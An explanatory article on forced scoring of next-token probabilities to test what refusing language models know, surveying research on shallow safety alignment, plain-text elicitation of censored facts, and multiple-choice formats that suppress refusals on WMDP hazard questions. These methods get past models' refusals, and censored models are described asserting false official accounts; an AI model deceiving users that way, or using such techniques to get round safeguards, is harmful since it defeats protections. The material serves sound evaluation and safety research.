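# Reading next-token probabilities to test what a refusing language model knows

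## What a refusal leaves unknown and what the probabilities measure

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and their developers train them to decline certain requests. A refusal shows how a model responded to one question on one occasion, but not whether the model holds the answer. One model may decline a question about a censored historical event because its developer trained it to avoid the subject, although the date and place are stored in it. Another may decline in the same words because the event never appeared in its training text. Testers who study safety or censorship, or who check whether a developer's attempt to delete information worked, need to tell these cases apart. One way is to write out a sentence that contains the answer, instead of asking the question,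 and read how much probability the model gives to each piece of the sentence.

When a model refuses to answer, a tester may want to know whether it would give the answer in ordinary use, whether anyone could get it to give the answer, or whether its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) contain the information at all. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, separates capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may show while completing them. In these terms, the first question is about propensity and the second is about capability. Containing the information is a weaker condition than either, because the weights can store a fact that no known prompt brings out. If the model gives the answer unprompted, all three questions are settled, unless it made a lucky guess. A refusal shows only how the model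 responds to that particular wording.

Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model knows. On PopQA, a set of harmless trivia questions, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) records a Llama model refusing 62.9% of the time and a Qwen model 1.7%. These figures can't show which model, if either, knows more trivia, since a model that nearly always answers may also be nearly always wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a more informative procedure, also using harmless factual questions. On the first pass, the model may return "unanswered". The second pass repeats the questions it refused, with an instruction that rules out that reply, and any correct answers reveal information that the first refusal concealed. For dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured knowledge and resistance to pressure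 separately in twelve commercial models, and found that models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance.

Refusals that mean "I don't know" are also hard to tell apart from refusals that mean "I won't say" by looking inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that the two share one dominant internal pattern and become distinct mainly in the network's final layers. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), a model instructed to withhold an answer never gave it, but a simple classifier recovered the answer from the model's internal activations every time.

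### How a text predictor comes to refuse

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The way text is divided into tokens varies by language. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising the constant *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. In the textbook's example with a four-word vocabulary, the text "So long and thanks for" produces scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and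 runs the model again.

Developers first train the model to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The model acquires most of its factual information during pretraining, because it can predict the words after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" more accurately if its weights encode the name. A base model has no policy on what to discuss and continues whatever text it receives.

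Models learn to refuse after pretraining. Developers first train the base model on instructions paired with good responses. They then use preference alignment, where each training example contains a request, a chosen reply and a rejected one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about embezzling money, where one reply declines and the other starts to help, and training pushes the model towards the reply that declines. This training further adjusts next-token probabilities, but it is not designed to erase what the model stored during pretraining. Training designed to do that is called unlearning. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that much of the information assistant models initially refused to give could still be read from inside the models, sometimes with classifiers trained on the base versions.

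The assistant also reads its input in a chat format, in which special markers divide the conversation into user turns and assistant turns. The model receives these turns as one continuous text. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains that the developer's standing instructions go before the user's words and that the model treats the entire string as context for what follows. A refusal is therefore a likely continuation of text in which a user has just asked for something and the assistant's turn is beginning.

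### Forced scoring

Forced scoring runs an existing text through the model and records the probability of each token, without having the model generate anything. The tester writes a sentence made up of an opening and a target, which is the few tokens that carry the fact. Software splits the sentence into tokens and passes the whole sequence through the model. At every position, the model produces a full probability distribution for the next token, based only on the tokens to its left. The tester then looks up the probability of each target token. Later predictions still use the written tokens, even where the model gave a different token a higher probability.

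The procedure comes from training, where it is called teacher forcing. During pretraining, the model receives the correct preceding tokens at each step, regardless of what it would have predicted, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. Forced scoring computes the same quantity without updating the weights.

A rule of elementary probability, the chain rule, combines the separate figures. For an opening *c* and a target of three tokens,

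P(t₁, t₂, t₃ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × P(t₃ | c, t₁, t₂)

where the vertical bar means "given". Longer targets add more factors of the same form. Since every factor is at most 1, products shrink fast. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) multiply five word probabilities for the sentence "I want English food" under a very simple model and arrive at 0.000031. Over a long text the product becomes too small for a computer to represent accurately, so software works with natural logarithms, which it can add. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less probable text.

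Suppose the software splits the name in the Woolf sentence into three tokens, "Virginia", "Wool" and "f". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Target token | Text to its left | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The author of "A Room of One's Own" is | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Wool | … is Virginia | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| f | … is Virginia Wool | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Whole target | | 0.36 | −1.02 |

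The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the logarithms add up to about −1.02. Dividing by three gives −0.34 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.71 at each step.

The 0.8 is the probability of "Wool" after a text that already contains "Virginia", which the tester supplied, not the probability that the model would name Woolf. A model that strongly favoured some other novelist might give "Virginia" a probability of only 0.001. The tester would still supply "Virginia", and "Wool" might still get 0.8, since not many famous writers share that first name. The 0.9 for the closing "f" mostly measures whether the model can finish spelling the name. Even the 0.36 for the whole target applies only after someone has written the text up to "is". The probability that the model would write such a sentence on its own is usually far smaller.

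Forced scoring takes little compute or human effort, because a short sentence needs only one pass through the model and nobody has to grade a written answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and it lists, as a research need, ways of "cheaply inferring the existence of rare or suppressed system capabilities". Forced scoring might meet the part of this need that concerns stored facts. It requires access to the probabilities of tokens that the tester chooses, which open-weight models allow and many commercial services don't.

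### From fill-in-the-blank tests to Hu and Levy

Researchers were using language models' predictions to test what facts they knew before chat assistants existed. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces the fill-in-the-blank format to work by Taylor in 1953. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) applied it to language models in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, with a test called LAMA. They turned facts from databases into sentences with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word, though whether this counts as knowledge is disputed. The best model, BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts drawn from Wikidata, and in its top ten for about 60%.

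The gap between those two figures suggests why probabilities are worth reading. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log-probability to one decimal place, −1.8, with Rome listed first. The correct answer is Florence, so scoring only the top word counts this as a miss. Petroni and colleagues also noticed that rewording a sentence could raise or lower the result, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. That argument holds for failures caused by clumsy wording, but it is weaker for successes, which may not reflect knowledge. They conceded that BERT might have learned which names occur together, and the 2021 review cites later work in which the model guessed answers from superficial cues in the wording.

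LAMA had no refusals to contend with, and it never compared reading probabilities with putting a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made that comparison. They used six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, all long since superseded. For each item they measured the relevant probabilities directly, and they also put the matter to the model as a question or instruction, in three different wordings. There were four tasks:

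- predicting the last word of a sentence, with 384 simple factual sentences and 222 items from news published in March 2023;
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" against "interview", with 395 pairs;
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The two grammar tasks shared a pool of 735 pairs.

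Direct measurement nearly always gave the best result, with exceptions such as the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. The two methods also disagreed on individual items, and they disagreed more as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. When asked to judge grammar, the models did better if the question showed both sentences instead of one. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, asking the model worked better on one task, identifying the better sentence 80% of the time, compared with 60% for direct measurement. Hu and Levy suggest that the extra Chinese text in the question may have helped the model, which was built mainly for English.

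Hu and Levy explain that a question tests both whether the model represents the distinction and whether it can report on it when asked. From the answer alone, an observer can't tell a failure to report from having nothing to report. Hu and Levy conclude that a negative result obtained by asking is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the ability in question. They studied grammar and plausibility, not refusals, but their argument also applies to refusals, which are failures to report caused by training rather than by confusion about the question. A trained "I can't help with that" is therefore even weaker evidence of ignorance than a muddled answer.

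Hu and Levy could not check whether token probabilities stay informative after the training that produces an assistant. OpenAI gave no access to these probabilities for its chat models, and it withdrew access for one other model two days before the paper's acceptance. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), scoring by log-probability is more common for models fresh from pretraining, while evaluators of assistants usually mark written answers. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. The tuned versions mostly kept their ability to separate plausible from implausible sentences. The clearest loss was in Mistral, where accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.73 on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored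 the nanny". The probabilities were still steadier than the model's answers, though not always more accurate. Asking the tuned Mistral to judge the same kind of pairs gave an accuracy of 0.84 with one wording and 0.50, which is chance, with another.

Later studies disagree about whether measuring probabilities directly works better than asking the model. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports that Llama-2-70B gave the right response a higher log-probability on every item of a comprehension test, although its yes-or-no answers on the same test had looked much worse. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar. Direct measurement did better for models below 70 billion parameters, asking did better from that size up, and the two methods agreed only weakly. Cho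 (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested implied meaning, such as whether "The movie is good" suggests that it is not excellent, and found that direct measurement did worse than asking in nearly every setting. One likely reason is that people seldom write down what they have just implied, so the correct inference is an improbable next sentence. Researchers still cite Hu and Levy as grounds for reading token probabilities, as *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) does, but the claim that direct measurement is generally better no longer holds for large models that answer when asked. The choice is different for a model that refuses, because asking it produces no answer to compare.

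A probability also doesn't mean much by itself. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as depending on both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. A model may reasonably assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to the correct "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia. Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, probability was informative within closely matched pairs but separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they were unmatched. Likewise, a true sentence about an obscure person can be less probable than a false one about a celebrity, so we can learn something about the model from the 0.36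 for Virginia Woolf only by comparing it with the figure for another novelist in the same slot.

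## Where refusal acts in a response and which prompt format to read

A refusal usually starts with the first words of a reply. If a user asks a censored model what set off the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the model might, at the start of the assistant's turn, give a probability of 0.95 to "I", which begins "I can't discuss that", and only 0.001 to "The", which could begin an answer (hypothetical figures). A tester instead supplies the words "The Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 began after the death of" and reads the probability of the correct name, Hu Yaobang. If training lowered only the chance that the model starts an answer, the probability of the name will be about the same as before that training.

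*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the chain rule to describe an extreme case. Training lowers the probability of an answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is then 0 × 1 = 0, so the model never writes it. A tester who scored the whole answer would conclude that the model lacked the information, even though scoring only a target later in the sentence would reveal it.

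### Comparing a model before and after safety training

To see how closely real models resemble this case, researchers compare a safety-trained model with its base model at each position in a text. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P is the safety-trained model's next-token distribution and Q is the base model's, then

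D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by the safety-trained model's probability. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and is otherwise positive. Swapping P and Q usually changes it. The table gives two positions with made-up probabilities, and treats all the remaining tokens as one.

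| Position | Safety-trained model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the reply | "I" 0.90, "The" 0.05, others 0.05 | "I" 0.10, "The" 0.50, others 0.40 | 1.76 |
| After "… began after the death of" | "Hu" 0.70, "Mao" 0.20, others 0.10 | "Hu" 0.75, "Mao" 0.15, others 0.10 | 0.01 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.90 × ln 9 + 0.05 × ln 0.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.125, or about 1.76.

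Qi and colleagues made this comparison for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two old open-weight models. They took 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark and got an answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran the base and safety-trained versions of each model on the same fixed answers, so this was forced scoring. In both families, the two versions' next-token probabilities diverged much more over the first few tokens than over the later ones.

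The result supports reading probabilities later in a sentence, but it doesn't guarantee that the training left any particular fact unaffected. The published curve averages over many answers, and most tokens in a long answer are ordinary words with no sensitive information. Training could therefore have lowered the probability of a few names or quantities without visibly raising the average divergence. Low divergence also shows only that the two versions make similar predictions, which they will do even for a fact the base model never learned.

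### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

These models began their refusals in very few ways. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' replies with refusal phrases. The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without such a phrase, and to 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal because pretraining text contains many sentences where someone declines and then doesn't help. Safety training can therefore succeed by making the opening words more likely and changing little else.

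Models get little training in refusing partway through a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for replies it has written itself. A model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the later part of a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for it.

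In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) define autoregressive consistency as a base model's tendency to become nearly certain of each next token once a reply is under way. Formally, for any small ε, there is a position after which the model gives every next token in the text a probability above 1 − ε. In ordinary training, the update to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 minus its current probability, so a token at 0.05 gets an update 95 times as large as a token at 0.99. Once the opening has made the rest of a refusal predictable, training on the later tokens changes the model very little.

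Their theorem extends this argument over many training steps, for both training on example replies and preference alignment. Under strong assumptions, it shows that predictions at late positions stay close to those of the base model. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities that two base Llama models gave to 256 refusals and 256 harmful replies. The averages rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and call this a "soft" version of the assumption. But at 0.5, half of the maximum push remains, so the mechanism can explain why the signal is weaker at later positions but not why it would be absent. The theorem also requires the step size to shrink as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total. It therefore applies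 to light training and doesn't establish what happens in long or intensive training.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the same concentration to position. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so they gather training signal from many places, while the signal for later tokens is diluted through long contexts. If this account is right, refusal training should have little effect on a name near the end of a long reply. If predictability matters instead, training could still strongly affect a name anywhere in a reply if the base model gave it a low probability, for example when preference training marked the reply as rejected. Facts that the base model predicted well would then change least.

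### Training that reaches later tokens

Developers can also train a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. Divergence from the base model rose substantially on the later tokens of the fixed harmful answers, while the model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Shallow refusal therefore results from how developers usually train models, and a tester can't assume it for every model.

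More recent methods make the assumption less safe. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A grading model rewards working that recognises harmful intent, a response free of harmful content throughout, agreement between the working and the answer, and usefulness. Because these rewards cover the whole response, they encourage changes to later tokens. Sun and colleagues report that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low in responses to general prompts.

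This weakens the case for reading later tokens, although it isn't a repeat of the 2024 test. The paper plots the result as a curve without giving numerical values, and it doesn't specify who wrote the scored responses. If they were fixed harmful answers, as in the earlier study, training changed the model's predictions for the tokens a tester would want to read. But high divergence might mean only that the base model would not have written such long and carefully reasoned refusals, if the responses were the trained model's own.

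In *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), the change appears in yet another place. The model assesses a request before it commits to a decision. The safety-trained model diverges from a version without the safety training across this assessment, most strongly near the token that states the decision, and then the two converge. Both versions differ sharply from the original base model from the first position onward, so where the change appears depends on the comparison model.

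A tester who has both sets of weights can measure the divergence at the target in the test sentences instead of relying on a curve from another model. If the divergence is small, refusal training probably had little effect on that prediction. If it is large, a low probability could mean either that the model never learned the fact or that training suppressed it.

### The assistant turn and plain text

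The same test sentence can be placed in different prompt formats. In the assistant turn, it follows a user's question and begins the model's reply. This format is closest to ordinary use and is where developers train refusals, so suppression that reaches later tokens should be strongest here. In plain text, the sentence appears without chat markers, as it might in an encyclopedia. Nobody has asked for anything, so a refusal would be an odd continuation.

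Experiments on Chinese models trained to censor political topics provide evidence that plain text can bring out withheld information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They chose the questions from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately in a set of 960 on 12 topics. For reference answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model verify them. They generated ten responses to every question with each method, and a grading model recorded which facts each response mentioned, omitted or contradicted.

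The most effective methods included plain-text completion, showing the model example questions and answers first, and training it on honest answers to unrelated questions. The first two also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which all scored below 30% for honesty when simply asked. Keeping the chat markers and having the two smaller models continue the user's turn gave less honest results than asking them. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's words and then wrote a censored reply. Avoiding the assistant's turn is therefore not enough if the surrounding text still looks like a chat.

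The study can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the markers, because the wording of its plain text also implied that an unbiased answer would follow. The completions were also notably longer than those from similar methods, which left more room to mention facts. Training on unrelated honest answers gave stronger evidence that the models held the information. Over ten responses per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have had the facts.

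No method removed all the false statements. This matters for forced scoring because these models often assert an official version of events instead of refusing. Training a model to repeat a false claim has to raise the probability of the words in that claim, not only of an opening such as "I can't". If a tester used the official version as a foil, it might outscore the truth even in a model that had also learned the true account. Casademunt and colleagues graded text that the models wrote rather than scoring fixed sentences, so their results support reading probabilities in plain text only indirectly.

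### Multiple choice

In multiple-choice tests, the model receives a question with lettered options, and the tester reads the probability of each letter at the point where the answer should begin. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026), Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues examined how this format affects refusals. They tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a published set of 3,668 four-option questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

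They asked every question in two ways. The multiple-choice version told the model to reply with a letter only, and they took the most probable token in the entire vocabulary as the answer. If that token was not A, B, C or D, they counted the answer as a refusal. For the open-ended version, they removed the options and reworded the questions that depended on them. Llama answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times, and the researchers searched the responses for phrases such as "I cannot". By their count, Llama refused in about 10% of these responses and Qwen in about 1%.

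Epifantsev and colleagues then sorted Llama's questions into those it never refused, those it refused in one to five of the ten attempts, and those it refused in six or more. Multiple-choice accuracy was roughly the same in all three groups, and Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions it usually refused when they were open-ended. In some subject areas, it was at least as accurate on those questions as on the ones it never refused. Qwen refused too rarely for three groups, so the researchers split its questions into two and found the same result. The correlation between refusals and correct answers was not statistically significant. There could still be a relationship, particularly since the often-refused groups were small, but a large one would probably have shown up.

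The researchers also used a tuned lens, which estimates the model's next-token prediction from the activations at each layer. With multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped within a few middle layers, 15 to 18 in Llama and 22 to 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model refused the open-ended version. With open-ended questions, the probability of a token that begins a refusal, such as "I", rose gradually from around layer 11 in Llama, and it rose higher for questions that the model usually refused. This gradual rise did not occur with multiple choice.

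A second measurement used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations pointing exactly along this direction and 0 for activations at right angles to it, shows how strongly a prompt brings refusal into play. These are the values for Llama at layer 11:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
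|---|---|
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |
| Often-refused WMDP questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |

Multiple-choice activations are about a third as similar to the refusal direction, which Epifantsev and colleagues describe as being about three times further from it. Even the open-ended questions scored well below the harmful comparison prompts, which fits with Llama answering most of WMDP. The difference had the same sign in Qwen, but all the values were near zero and the refused groups contained only 40 and 27 questions.

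To test for cause and effect, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. On questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly as multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect was modest, since the correct letter remained far more likely than a refusal. In Qwen, switching off heads did not bring the refusal back.

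The instruction to give only a letter mattered more than the options. When the prompt contained the question and the options without that instruction, Llama's probability for the refusal token was about 0.5 on the often-refused questions. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The results were similar for three wordings of the instruction, and whether it was in the developer's message or the user's.

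Epifantsev and colleagues present this result as a warning against using WMDP scores as evidence that a model behaves safely, because the scores reveal little about whether it would refuse. The same result can be an advantage for a tester who wants to measure knowledge separately from refusal. However, the format has the drawback of showing the model the correct answer alongside three wrong ones. The model may recognise an answer it could not produce, and guessing alone gives 25% accuracy.

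### When the first token differs from the written answer

Reading a letter's probability assumes that the model would begin its reply with a letter, which many assistants don't do. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the answer the model went on to write. They tested six open-weight chat models on 414 opinion-survey questions and on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. On the opinion questions, the letter and the written answer differed up to 66.2% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat, and far less often for the largest Llama2 model.

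Refusals caused part of the disagreement. When a model writes "I don't hold opinions on this", the tester can still rank the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position, even if all four are tiny. On MMLU's moral scenarios subject, Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in writing, while its first-token choices scored far higher. Much of the disagreement had other causes. Some replies began with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and others followed the prompt too literally. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat. When the prompt told the model to start with a letter but gave no sample answer, the method chose C 32.1% of the time.

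*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that the method can seriously underestimate what a model knows. The table shows the results on MMLU.

| Model | Disagreement between first token and written answer | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
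| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7b | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Gemma's first-token score was not much better than guessing, although the model could answer half of the questions. It usually began by repeating the word "Answer:" instead of giving a letter. Reading a later position made the first-token answers slightly more consistent, but the written answers were still more consistent. For every model except Mistral, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options or added typing errors.

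These models date from 2023 and 2024. With the newer models in the WMDP study, the strict instruction made a letter the most probable token almost every time. A tester can check this by adding up the letters' probabilities. If the sum is small, the ranking among the letters is weak evidence of the answer the model would give.

Forced scoring of a full sentence avoids the problem of how a reply begins, because the tester supplies the words before the target. After "began after the death of", for example, a name should come next whatever the model's conversational habits. The score may still be unreliable in other ways. Wang and colleagues, in the first of the two papers, tested only first tokens and called for similar comparisons of methods that score whole candidate answers.

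### Base models as a comparison

Many base models refuse harmful requests despite having had no training to refuse, which makes them an imperfect comparison for a safety-trained model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and searched the replies for common refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

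One likely cause of these refusals is the training text. By the time developers trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the web contained many ChatGPT conversations, including refusals. Comments on the post say that Google filtered "unwanted or unsafe utterances" out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the later Qwen2 was trained partly on synthetic text and examples of instructions. But LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, usually in short, blunt sentences unlike those of its chat version. The prompts may explain some of its refusals, because they labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, and people expect an assistant to decline some requests. A comment on the post reports that another older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of the instructions when the prompt had simple labels and 100% when it began with a description of a helpful, polite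 assistant. Many of those refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help.

A base model shows what a particular model predicted before its assistant training, which may differ from what it would have predicted if it had never encountered refusals. This difference can be largest in a chat format. In plain text the base model is less likely to refuse, but filtering may have removed the fact from its training data. If the base and chat versions both give the target a low probability, comparing them can't show whether the fact was missing from the start or both versions suppress it. Distinguishing these explanations requires another reference model that is known to have the information, and internal probes can provide a further check.

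### Access to token probabilities

A tester with an open-weight model can do forced scoring, because they run the model themselves and can read the full next-token distribution at every position. The comparisons above from Qi and colleagues, Epifantsev and colleagues, and both Wang papers all used open-weight models.

A commercial service may return log-probabilities and still not support the test. Some interfaces return them only for tokens the model generates. The tester can then read the probability of an answer letter in a multiple-choice test, because the letter is the next token, but not the probability of a name in the middle of a supplied sentence. An interface may also list only the most probable tokens. If the target or foil is missing from the list, the tester learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the least probable token listed, which is not enough to compare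 two unlikely names. Multiple choice is therefore often the easiest format to use on a commercial service, even where a full test sentence would be more informative.

Providers can also change these terms, so it helps to check the current documentation for the exact model version before designing a test. The test depends on whether the provider returns log-probabilities for supplied text or only for generated text, and for how many alternative tokens. People trying to get around a model's safeguards can also misuse access to token probabilities.

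## Writing the test sentences

The wording of a test sentence can decide the result before any model has read it. To turn the Tiananmen sentence into a complete test, a tester would take these steps in order:

1. State the fact as one claim with one correct answer: the death of Hu Yaobang set off the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.
2. Write an opening that stops just before the answer and doesn't give it away, such as "The Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 began after the death of".
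3. Mark the target, "Hu Yaobang".
4. Write foils of the same type and length, such as "Zhou Enlai", "Zhao Ziyang" and "Ye Jianying", who were all senior Chinese politicians.
5. Add paraphrases, such as "In April 1989, students gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn".
6. Add control sentences on harmless facts of similar difficulty, such as "Japan's Showa era ended in 1989 with the death of Emperor", with the target "Hirohito".

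The method suits facts with short, definite answers. Petroni and colleagues used databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. The object becomes the target and should come last in the test sentence, so that the whole opening comes before it. An explanation or a chain of reasoning has no single target, so a tester has to break it into separate facts or use another method.

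### Scoring only the words that carry the fact

A model can predict much of a sentence without knowing the fact it states. Any competent model can predict "name is" after "The author's full", even if it has never come across the author. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, therefore score only the words that carry the fact. To check whether unlearning had removed facts about invented authors, they split 400 answers into a prefix and a target. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", the target is the name.

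Including those words dilutes the result. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the name takes up two of them. A model that has the fact gives the name an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, a model without it gives −4, and both average −1 on the other 18 tokens. The two models differ by 3.8 per token on the name, but by only 0.38 over the whole sentence (−0.92 versus −1.30). A small difference in writing style could hide a gap that size.

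The dilution matters less when a tester compares a target with a foil in the same model. *BEAR* (2024), a test of factual knowledge, puts each of a fixed set of answers into the same sentence and ranks them by the log-probability of the whole sentence, so the shared wording can't change the ranking. But when the tester compares two models or two facts, the surrounding words no longer cancel out.

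A target can also be too long. One of Lee and colleagues' targets is "Seoul, South Korea", as the birthplace of an author called Ji-Yeon Park. "Seoul" alone would be a better target, because "South Korea" is almost certain to follow it and so adds tokens without adding evidence.

### Choosing foils

If the foils are of a different type from the target, the test may only measure whether the model recognises what kind of word comes next. For example, if "Hu Yaobang" gets a higher probability than "Shanghai" after "the death of", that shows only that the model expects a person. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this effect in BERT-large, the older model that did best on LAMA. They put ten solved examples, such as other people and their birthplaces, in front of each LAMA sentence, and accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. But among candidates of the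 correct type, such as cities, the rank of the right answer improved in 33% of cases, fell in 31% and stayed the same in 35%. The examples had taught the model to expect a city, but hardly helped it to pick the right one.

Foils also need to fit the grammar as well as the target does. *Constructing Cloze Questions Generatively* (2024), on writing fill-in-the-blank exam questions by computer, gives the sentence "the name for a biologist who studies fungi is ___", with the answer "mycologists". The question's original foils are "egyptologists", "musicologists" and "oncologists". The computer's foils are "zoologist", "chemist" and "anthropologist". These are closer in meaning, but they are singular, so they fit the sentence better than the plural answer does. A language model might assign a higher probability to "zoologist" for its grammar alone. The paper's judges rated each foil from 0, for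 obviously wrong, to 2, for leaving real doubt about the answer. Testers can use the same scale to weed out weak foils.

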